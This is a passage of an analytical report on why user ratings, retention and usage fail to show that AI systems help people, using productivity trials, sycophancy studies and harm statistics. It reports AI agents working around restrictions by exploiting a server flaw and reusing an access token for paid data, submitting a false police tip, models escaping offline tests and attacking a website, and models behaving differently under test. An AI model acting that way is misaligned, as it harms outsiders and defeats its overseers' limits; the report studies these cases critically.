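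Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them grew over time in the American trial and faded in the British one. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the British researchers varied warmth and the Americans varied agreement, with different models and different questions. Still, a developer can't assume that a fault will eventually show up in ratings.

Repeated use can change ratings even when the system stays the same. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, one had a profile of the user from a questionnaire, and one had neither. How competent, useful and close to them participants found the chatbot depended more on repeated exposure than on which version they had. A developer who compares day-one ratings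 with day-five ratings may therefore be measuring familiarity, and needs a second group that has used another version for just as long.

Akbulut and colleagues dropped anyone who missed a daily session, which is reasonable in an experiment. A developer who surveys only current users has the same gap in its data, with less justification. Suppose 1,000 people start using a product, 400 leave disappointed, and 540 of the remaining 600 say they are satisfied. The survey would show 90% satisfaction, though only 54% of those who started are satisfied.

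Surveys that ask people to reflect may do better, if the questions are specific. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what kinds of support they would want when discussing a personal problem. People wanted much more emotional support and recognition of their strengths from friends and family than from an AI, but wanted practical information from both about equally. In a separate experiment with 391 people, a sycophantic chatbot gave more emotional support and recognition than a neutral one, but no more practical information. Its advantage was therefore in the kinds of support that people in the first study wanted less from an AI. The sycophantic chatbot would have scored no higher on a survey question like "Did you learn anything useful?", but it might well have received more thumbs-up ratings.

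People can also judge reasoning when they can see it. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which few people took up moral advice that an AI had justified badly. That's encouraging for the premise, but flattering advice can come with reasons that look good. People reflecting on a conversation can only use what they know, so those in Sharma and colleagues' data who had adopted false beliefs could reflect for a long time without changing their minds.

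### Why coming back can mean two things

Retention seems harder to inflate than ratings because returning takes time, but it is a sign of benefit only if people return because the system helps them. They may also return out of dependence, because they find it hard to stop using the system or to manage without it. In that case, the second premise of the argument from uptake, that users are free to stop, also fails.

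Kirk and colleagues measured how much people liked the chatbot separately from how much they wanted it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Over the four weeks, people came to enjoy the warm versions less and feel less understood by them. Yet they grew sadder about saying goodbye to the chatbot, more so with the warm versions, and were more likely to intend to seek out AI companions in future. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. A developer who looked only at retention would see that people still wanted the chatbot but not that they liked it less.

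Users found the moderately warm versions most appealing and also became most attached to them, so a developer that released the users' favourite would have released roughly the version most likely to create attachment.

Attachment isn't necessarily bad. Kirk and colleagues point out that novelty also fades in good human relationships while attachment deepens. They were worried because feelings of connection declined as attachment grew, and because a month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health. But a lack of benefit isn't the same as harm. Many people do a crossword every day without becoming healthier or happier, and that isn't a reason to stop them.

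Signs of dependence also appear in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues found severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500 Claude conversations. Some of these users asked whether to shower or eat first, and some kept coming back after saying they meant to act independently. All of them would count as retained users, probably among the most loyal.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters. Of 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered a second one about a year later, and 331 of those (75%) were still using chatbots, which most companies would consider a success. But people who kept up AI companionship tended to have lower well-being, which the researchers linked to spending less time with other people. Lonelier people may be more likely to stay, and nearly two thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey, though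 the researchers adjusted for the dropouts. The study shows that high retention and low well-being can occur in the same group, but it can't show that the chatbots caused the low well-being.

Depending on a system doesn't prove that it is bad for the user. Someone who can't read without glasses depends on them and is much better off for having them, and a blind user who relies on an AI to describe their surroundings may be in the same position. Usage logs look the same whether someone returns every day because the system helps or because they can't stop. Asking returning users whether they have tried to cut down, and whether they wish they used it less, would identify some of those who can't stop. It would miss anyone who is getting worse and believes that the chatbot is the one thing helping.

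## Whether use shows that a system improves people's work

It seems easier for users to tell whether a system serves them at work than when they seek personal advice, because they can time their tasks and check the results. But few people routinely do either, and many use an AI tool at work because their employer wants them to. Uptake is therefore good evidence that a system improves people's work only if their use and approval correlate with how well they perform, and if they are free to stop using it.

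### Sixteen developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, timed 16 experienced programmers working with and without AI in early 2025. The programmers contributed to large open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. Each listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that job. When they could, they were free to use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant.

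The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, though the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Developers took longer over their work when they could use AI, but they rarely stopped using it, although they were free to do so if they noticed they were losing time. In the screen recordings that the researchers analysed, developers used AI on about five out of six tasks where they could. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. A manager looking only at the usage figures would have seen a popular tool with high retention and missed the slowdown.

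These developers were reasonably careful judges of their work. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, and logged their own hours. Three quarters of them read every line of the AI's code. But their logs recorded only how long each task took, so they still had to guess how long the same task would have taken with AI if they had worked without it, or the reverse. Timing your work can't show whether a tool helps unless you also have similar work done without it.

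The developers may also have been trading speed for ease. Some told the researchers that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and Becker and colleagues thought the 69% figure too high to be explained by misjudged speed alone. A developer could reasonably prefer 71 easy minutes to 60 tiring ones. If that was the reason they used the tool, uptake correctly showed that it was good for them, but would have misled an employer who wanted the work done sooner.

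The 19% slowdown is now dated, since it was measured on 16 people using early-2025 models on code they knew better than almost anyone. The slowdown seemed larger on the tasks they knew best, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to unfamiliar code or small new projects. The lasting finding is that skilled people, after many hours of use, thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

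### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many programmers had switched to agents such as Claude Code. The results METR (2026) published in February point in the opposite direction from those of the first trial.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Range consistent with the data |
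|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 (16 developers) | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates are consistent with no effect, and METR doesn't trust them. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

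A trial can miss a speed-up if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI would halve the time on four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save four of the 20 hours, or 20%. If the developer withholds those four tasks because they don't want to do them by hand, the trial measures no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that developers in early 2026 were likely to be gaining more from AI than a year earlier. It calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

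Refusing to give up a tool is some evidence that the tool is valuable. It is stronger evidence than a thumbs-up, since a developer who turned down METR's offer gave up $50 an hour for working on tasks of their own choosing. But the refusal doesn't show how large the benefit is, or that the benefit is speed. One participant compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), an interview study of people who run organisations' computer systems, found the same shift in what feels normal. One of its participants could finish a day's task in 15 to 30 minutes with AI and found doing it manually frustrating. The study also found that organisations overlook the human effort behind AI-generated work, so AI can seem faster than it is.

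The refusals also removed from the study the people METR most needed to time. A company that releases a tool to its staff in stages will have the same problem, because the more people like the tool, the fewer will agree to work without it. The company therefore needs to set up its comparison group before use of the tool becomes routine.

### Reported gains and measured gains

Because timing people's work is so difficult, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work 1.4 to two times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. The two gains can differ because people are tempted to do more of the work that AI makes quick. A researcher might spend ten minutes building an interactive chart that would once have taken a day, even though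 it may barely matter to the project.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to pay, and METR estimated the salaries with an AI model. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people gave answers that implied at least a tenfold gain on two measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

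In other research too, surveys tend to show larger gains than measurements do. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, puts self-reported and vendor-reported gains at the top of the range and independently measured gains at the bottom, with roughly 70 percentage points between the extremes. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, also found that positive results were strongest where researchers asked about perceived productivity. The wording of survey questions may be part of the reason. If a survey asks whether people agree that a tool made them faster, people it slowed down give the same answer as people it didn't affect.

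But the comparison is a little unfair to the surveys because, as METR points out, most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are more recent and concern much better tools. METR knows of only one study that both surveyed and timed the same people, its own trial of 16 developers. Some experiments have also found gains. *Vibe Coding* lists one that randomised access to AI among 4,867 developers at three organisations and found that those with access completed 26% more tasks a week. Becker and colleagues object that developers can split one job into several smaller ones, so a higher count need not mean more work.

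METR's most recent result comes from an investigation of how much Anthropic's own AI systems were speeding up its research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded in late 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted some of the findings, and the figure measures the company's progress, not how long individual tasks took. Still, it is strong evidence that the slowdown of early 2025 doesn't reflect how the best tools now affect the people who build them.

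### More code, but not more finished software

A worker can be right that a tool makes them faster even if their employer benefits little. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million records of work at 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendar entries. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't yet. This comparison accounts for trends that affect every firm, but not for the possibility that firms adopt AI when they expect to grow.

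TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that developers produced 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more sets of changes after firms adopted agents. But the researchers found no statistically significant increase in completed software. Colleagues at these firms had to review more code, ask for more revisions and write more comments, and the average review time rose from about seven days to ten and a half.

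None of this would appear in the developers' own usage or ratings. A developer who gets a feature written in an afternoon has good reason to like the agent, but the extra work falls on whoever reviews the feature. Leaders can also be satisfied when there are problems further down. *Vibe Coding* includes a vendor's survey of more than 200 technology leaders, in which 92% were confident in AI-written code, though 81% reported more faults in live software linked to it.

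### Copilot in the British government

In late 2024 the British government gave thousands of civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. Evaluations of the rollout used different methods, and comparing them shows how much the findings can depend on the method.

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers a three-month trial with 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. From the start, the trial counted user satisfaction as part of Copilot's value. About 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once in any 30-day period. In a survey near the end, 7,115 people gave it an average satisfaction score of 7.7 out of 10, and 82% said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it.

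The trial's best-known result is that Copilot saved each user 26 minutes a day. Respondents estimated their own savings by picking a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour, and the evaluators averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. The evaluators did not time any work. The respondents were also mostly keen users. Only 2% said they hadn't used Copilot, whereas about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a given month, according to usage data. If everyone who didn't reply saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 staff would be about 9 minutes a day. If the respondents judged their own savings correctly, the true average is probably between 9 and 26 minutes.

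The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial but ran its own evaluation of its 1,000 licences. According to its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), about 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. The department asked everyone to keep a diary for a week, recording each task, how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without. Of the 300 people whose diaries it analysed, 72% were satisfied and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. Most of the others didn't answer the question. Volunteers were no more satisfied than the randomly chosen staff, but they were about twice as likely to return a diary.

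The department made two useful corrections to the estimated time savings. It counted the time people spent as lost when they threw away Copilot's output, and when they did a task only because they had Copilot. With these corrections, the estimate for generating images went from an hour and a half saved per task to half an hour lost, and the estimate for data analysis fell from two hours saved to 36 minutes.

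It also observed 11 people doing set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results for accuracy out of five. The table compares these results with the share of diary entries in which people said they were satisfied with Copilot for each kind of task.

| Task | Time with Copilot / without (minutes) | Accuracy with Copilot / without | Satisfied in the diaries |
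|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 13 / 42 | 4.0 / 2.5 | At least 74% |
| Writing emails | 7.5 / 7.7 | 4.3 / 4.0 | At least 74% |
| Making slides | 11 / 18.5 | 1.5 / 5.0 | 54% |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 / 20.5 | 1.5 / 2.7 | At least 74% |

Users' opinions matched the test results for three of the four tasks. Copilot helped with summaries and did slightly better on emails, and people liked it for both. It made slides quickly but inaccurately, and many people noticed the inaccuracy. It made the Excel analysis slower and less accurate, but people were still satisfied with it. A wrong total is harder to spot than a clumsy slide. Each comparison had only two or three people on each side, so any of these differences could reflect who took part, and the department says to treat them with caution.

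The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement. But the department says measuring productivity "was not a key aim" and that it collected little data on it, so these findings don't show that Copilot failed to raise productivity. Some benefits wouldn't show up as productivity in any case. For example, a person with a hearing disability said meeting summaries let them relax enough to take a sip of water without fear of missing something.

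In a third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot to 3,549 staff for six months and surveyed both users and a comparison group without it (DWP, 2026). *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day, and 73% of users reported better work. Surveying a comparison group is better than asking users to imagine working without Copilot, but people in both groups were still describing their own work.

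### Use that employers require, reward or switch on

All of these studies assume that people who use a tool have chosen to. When an employer makes a tool compulsory, uptake is close to 100% whether the tool is good or bad. In the earlier example of 100 updates, every update would pass a test based on use, so 20% of the approved updates would still be harmful. Under a mandate, refusal is more informative than use, because staff who risk trouble to avoid a tool probably have a reason.

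Rewarding use weakens the evidence in the same way. In 2026 several technology companies ranked their staff by how many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, they used. Fortune (2026) reported in April that an employee leaderboard at Meta had recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million for each of its approximately 85,000 staff. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Staff could earn titles such as "Token Legend", according to The Decoder, and some left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals.

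Amazon employees did much the same, running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb its leaderboard, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon had told them that usage counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Employees can therefore feel compelled to use a tool even when no rule requires it. Meta took down its leaderboard after The Information reported on it, and by July both companies had scrapped the tracking, Fortune (2026) reported. An Amazon executive had told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

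This is an example of Goodhart's law. Employees don't pay for the tokens they use, so even honest ones have no reason to ask whether a task is worth its cost to the company. According to Fortune, Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then introduced a cap. Some of that spending may have bought useful work, but a token count can't distinguish useful work from waste.

The rankings had a rationale. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive, though he thought Amazon's approach was unhealthy. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. Even if he is right about that engineer, an average engineer might not improve by spending more. Employers can reasonably use rewards to get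 people to try a tool, but to learn whether it helps, they should look at who still uses it after the reward ends.

Tools that are on by default pose a milder version of the problem. Suppose a company turns on automatic email summaries for 1,000 staff, and 950 still have them a month later. Perhaps 200 find them useful and the other 750 have never opened the settings menu. If the company had left the summaries off and 200 people had turned them on, that smaller number would have been better evidence that people wanted them. Google's user count for AI Overviews has the same weakness on a much larger scale.

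### Where uptake is most informative

Uptake is most informative about a tool when users learn quickly whether it worked, can check the result themselves, and can stop using it without penalty. Customer support comes close to meeting these conditions. Agents often learn within minutes whether a suggested reply solved the customer's problem, so those who keep using the suggestions probably have good reason. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that adopting AI doesn't guarantee higher productivity, cites a field experiment in which AI raised support agents' productivity by 15% on average and by about 36% for novices. Even here, uptake would be much less informative if the employer displayed each agent's usage on a screen, because agents might feel pressure to use the tool.

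The same paper cites an experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved their work on tasks within its abilities and made it worse on tasks beyond its abilities. Consultants usually can't tell from a confident draft which kind of task they have, and the client may not discover mistakes for months. Heavy use by consultants is therefore weak evidence that the drafts are good.

The people who gain most from a tool may also be the least able to check its output. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant, and scored the answers. AI improved everyone's performance and closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated people. Those who had used AI did no worse than the others on a later task without it, so they hadn't simply handed over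 the work. Scoring was needed to establish these gains, because someone who couldn't have solved the problem alone can't easily tell a good solution from one that is only plausible.

Continued use is also better evidence about qualities that users can check. METR's 16 developers could check the code, so their continued use was decent evidence that Cursor's code was worth having, but they couldn't check whether it made them faster. If METR had shown each of them their average times with and without AI, and 69% had kept using Cursor anyway, that would have been good evidence that they found the tool worth the extra 11 minutes per hour.

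## Harms to other people and rare harms

User signals cover only users, so they don't capture the extra hours a colleague spends reviewing AI-written code. The third premise of the argument from uptake is that a system's users are also the people it affects, and user signals can show the whole effect of a release only if that is true. The premise fails most seriously when people use a system to harm someone else.

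### Grok and the people in the photographs

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Around the start of 2026, X users had the account edit pictures of real people to show them undressed, and it posted the results there. Reports also described sexualised images of children.

The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. The "minimal attire" category is broader than abuse, because it could include swimsuit pictures that people requested of themselves.

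A user who asks an image editor to undress a woman in a photograph, and gets the image, is probably satisfied and likely to come back. The woman may not have an account. Suppose 1,000 people try the editor, and 50 of them each use it to undress photographs of four acquaintances, 200 people in all. The editor has harmed those 200 people, yet all 1,000 users may be satisfied. If the developer then blocks these requests and annoys the 50, satisfaction falls from 100% to 95%, so the fix appears to have made the editor worse.

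Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. X replied in time, but on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

X held its users responsible, announcing at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to a BBC report copied in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*. Musk said the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship". IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that by mid-January X had said Grok would stop editing images of real people to undress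 them in places where this is illegal.

Ofcom welcomed X's measures but continued its investigation. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* adds that California opened a similar inquiry, as Britain's Information Commissioner's Office later did. On 3 February Ofcom set out its next steps and explained that the Online Safety Act has limitations when it comes to AI chatbots.

X was right that people who ask for such images are responsible for asking. Every general-purpose tool has some malicious users, and people don't judge cameras by theirs. But a camera maker can't stop someone from taking a particular picture, whereas X could have had Grok refuse a request. Before widening access, a developer also needs to know how many of the next million users will do the same thing, and blaming users doesn't help it estimate that.

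The images caused an outcry partly because Grok's account posted them in public. If an app had returned them privately, the people in the photographs might never have known, and the only evidence would have been in the developer's records.

### Agents that act on outsiders

Unlike someone who makes a fake nude, a person who uses an AI agent may harm an outsider without knowing it, because the agent visits websites and fills in forms on its own. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several cases in which Claude models did things on real websites that they should not have done.

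On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

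The police website marked Claude's false tip as spam, so no detective received it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic had found it on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

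Most of the other cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. In one, a model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code, and used it to run commands and finish the calculation. In another, an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5, which found that a state agency's dashboard gives every visitor an access token and used one to get data that the agency charges for.

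The researcher presumably got the data. If Claude had stopped when it reached the fee, the task would have failed, and a user would probably have rated the model less helpful. So a developer that favours versions with more satisfied users or more completed tasks may also favour versions that get around other people's restrictions.

Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact, and the public evidence mostly supports that. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, a State Department spokesman said Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 visa applications, which the department did not process because they were all incomplete. Still, the police tip was harmless because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not control.

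Having few users limits harm less well for agents, because an agent with one user can reach any public website. All of Anthropic's cases came from tests or internal use, so they affected outsiders at a stage when only the company's staff are usually assumed to be exposed.

### What a small trial can miss

Other harms are so rare that an early stage may not include a single case. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, for example because the chatbot encourages someone to stop taking essential medicine. Each conversation then has a 0.99999 chance of avoiding such a failure. If the developer tries the system in 50,000 conversations, the chance that none goes badly wrong is 0.99999^50,000, or about 61%. A developer who saw no bad conversations could easily think the system was safe.

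The table shows what happens in trials of different sizes if the true rate of bad conversations is one in 100,000. The last column gives the highest rate the developer can't reasonably rule out after seeing no bad conversations, which doesn't depend on the true rate.

| Conversations in the trial | Bad conversations expected | Chance of seeing none | Highest plausible rate if there were none |
|---|---|---|---|
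| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 1 in 17,000 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | Less than 0.01% | 1 in 330,000 |

The last column follows the "rule of three", which is that if an event doesn't happen in *n* trials, its rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. To derive it, find the rate *p* at which a clean trial would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

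When *p* is small, the left-hand side is very close to *e* raised to the power −*pn*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *pn* is about 3 and *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. At any higher rate, the trial would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no bad conversations.

After 50,000 conversations without a bad one, the rate of bad conversations could therefore still be 6 in 100,000. If the developer then released the system to everyone and people had a billion conversations with it, up to 60,000 could go badly wrong. At the assumed rate of one in 100,000, about 10,000 would.

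The rule also assumes that the developer would have recognised every bad conversation. If nobody looked, zero reported cases says nothing about the rate.

### Why retention can't reveal it

Rare harms barely change retention, even if the people harmed leave. Suppose half of all users normally come back after a month, and one user in 100,000 leaves because of a terrible experience. An A/B test would have to detect a fall in retention from 50% to 49.999%.

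A common formula for the size of each group in an A/B test is

users per group = 16 × variance ÷ difference²

To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a test needs 16 × variance ÷ difference² users in each group. For a yes-or-no result such as returning, the variance is the share who return times the share who don't, or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference here is 0.00001, so the test needs 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.00001² = 40 billion users per group, about five times the number of people alive.

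Retention is a poor way to detect the harm because people come and go for many other reasons. With 10 million users in each group, the number who return would typically differ between groups by nearly 2,000 by chance alone, while the harm would reduce it by only about 100.

The calculation also overstates how well retention detects harm, because it assumes that harmed users leave. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters describe people who came back for many hours every day. If harm makes people use a system more, a large enough A/B test would record that harm as an improvement.

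### OpenAI's estimate of users in distress

A developer can count signs of harm directly. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

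The 0.07% figure, which represents 560,000 people, doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. As OpenAI points out, mental distress exists in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are unwell. Some of these people probably had symptoms before they used ChatGPT, and some may have received good advice from it. To estimate how many cases ChatGPT caused or made worse, researchers would need to know how many similar people would have had symptoms without it.

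OpenAI's estimate also depends on software that classifies conversations, and with cases this rare, false alarms could make the figure too high. It could also be too low, because someone whose beliefs a chatbot has distorted may write nothing that looks like psychosis. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people could be prone to delusional thinking.

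OpenAI could get causal evidence by comparing the same kind of count between two randomly chosen groups. Suppose 0.07% of people using the old version show these signs, compared with 0.09% of people using the new one. Because the groups were random, the new version probably caused the difference. By the same formula, detecting it would take roughly 300,000 users per group. Detecting it from retention alone would take 100 million per group, even if every additional person in distress stopped using the product.

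OpenAI also measured how well its models replied to people in distress, which it can control more directly than how many distressed people use ChatGPT. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of replies that broke its guidelines in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. In a separate test on 677 difficult replies, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

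### Late harms, new users and greater scale

The rule of three applies only to harms that can happen during the trial. If a harm takes two months to develop, a two-week trial won't show it, even with a hundred million users.

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 to get help with schoolwork. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. He died in April. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A test in his first month would have shown him using ChatGPT for homework.

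Developers have since partly fixed this. Nina Vasan's Stanford laboratory compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025, and she found the newer model better at recognising mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic warned a year later that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations.

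Early users may also be less vulnerable than later ones. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one in 1,000 users who are prone to delusions and nobody else. If 10% of the public are prone to delusions, it will harm one user in 10,000. If the developer first tests it on healthy volunteers and its own staff, and only 1% of them are prone to delusions, it will harm one tester in 100,000. The developer would then need about 300,000 testers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, compared with about 30,000 members of the public.

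Some harms depend on how many people use the system. One false tip about a murder ends up in a spam folder, but if 100,000 people had agents that sometimes sent false tips, the police might have to stop relying on online tips. A small stage can't show this, however long it lasts. A small stage may also have no malicious users, especially if the developer chose every tester. They may only arrive when anyone can sign up.

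### Finding rare harms through wide use

One could reply that these arguments favor releasing a system widely. If a harm happens once in 100,000 conversations, a developer needs hundreds of thousands of conversations to find it, and only real users can supply them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can put a model in every environment, so the company combines tests with observations of real use. It also reports that models often behave differently when they think they are being tested. In one study, models that were especially likely to reason about what was expected of them in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

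The reply is right that wide use produces more cases, but the developer learns about a case only if it can detect it. Suppose a monitoring system catches one bad conversation in ten. The developer would then need about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance of catching one, and by that point about 30 people would have had one. If the developer monitors only the number of users, it will catch none at any scale. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users in early 2025, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

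Looking for rare events takes a lot of work. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after learning that some of its models had reached the open internet during security tests that were supposed to be offline, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It found four such models, one of which had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

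False alarms add to reviewers' work. If one conversation in 100,000 is bad, a million conversations contain about ten bad ones. A monitor that wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 1,000 will flag about 1,000 harmless ones, or roughly 100 for every bad one. A less sensitive monitor would save time but miss more bad conversations. Reviewing conversations also intrudes on users' privacy, though a developer can reduce this by having a model sort them first, as Anthropic did in its study of Claude conversations.

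Developers can sometimes find rare harms without wide use. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, became concerned about people who relied on Replika, an AI companion app built on OpenAI's technology. She asked the model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Targeted tests like hers need far fewer conversations. If a model fails in one of every 50 conversations with people in crisis, 150 such conversations give a 95% chance of seeing a failure, even if the failure is extremely rare in ordinary use.

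Monitoring should also cover people who aren't users. The women in the Grok images needed a way to report the images without an account, and the developer needed to count their reports when it decided whether to keep the feature. The developer of an agent also needs a record of every form the agent submits and every server it contacts, because outsiders may not notice what it did and so can't complain, as with the tip the Philadelphia police had never seen.

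Slow detection also increases the number of people harmed. If people have a million conversations a day with a chatbot and one in 100,000 goes badly wrong, ten people are harmed each day. If the developer took 72 days to notice, as Anthropic did with the false tip, about 720 people would have been harmed by then. After Anthropic's October report, Trump administration officials said that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties, but a company can't do that until it discovers the problem.

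## Safety testing as the condition for wider release

A developer can test for a harm before anyone suffers it. The developer names the harm, decides which test result would be too dangerous, and then tests whether the system can cause the harm or tends to. If the result is too dangerous, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and widens access only if they work. This safety criterion can hold back a system even if all its users like it.

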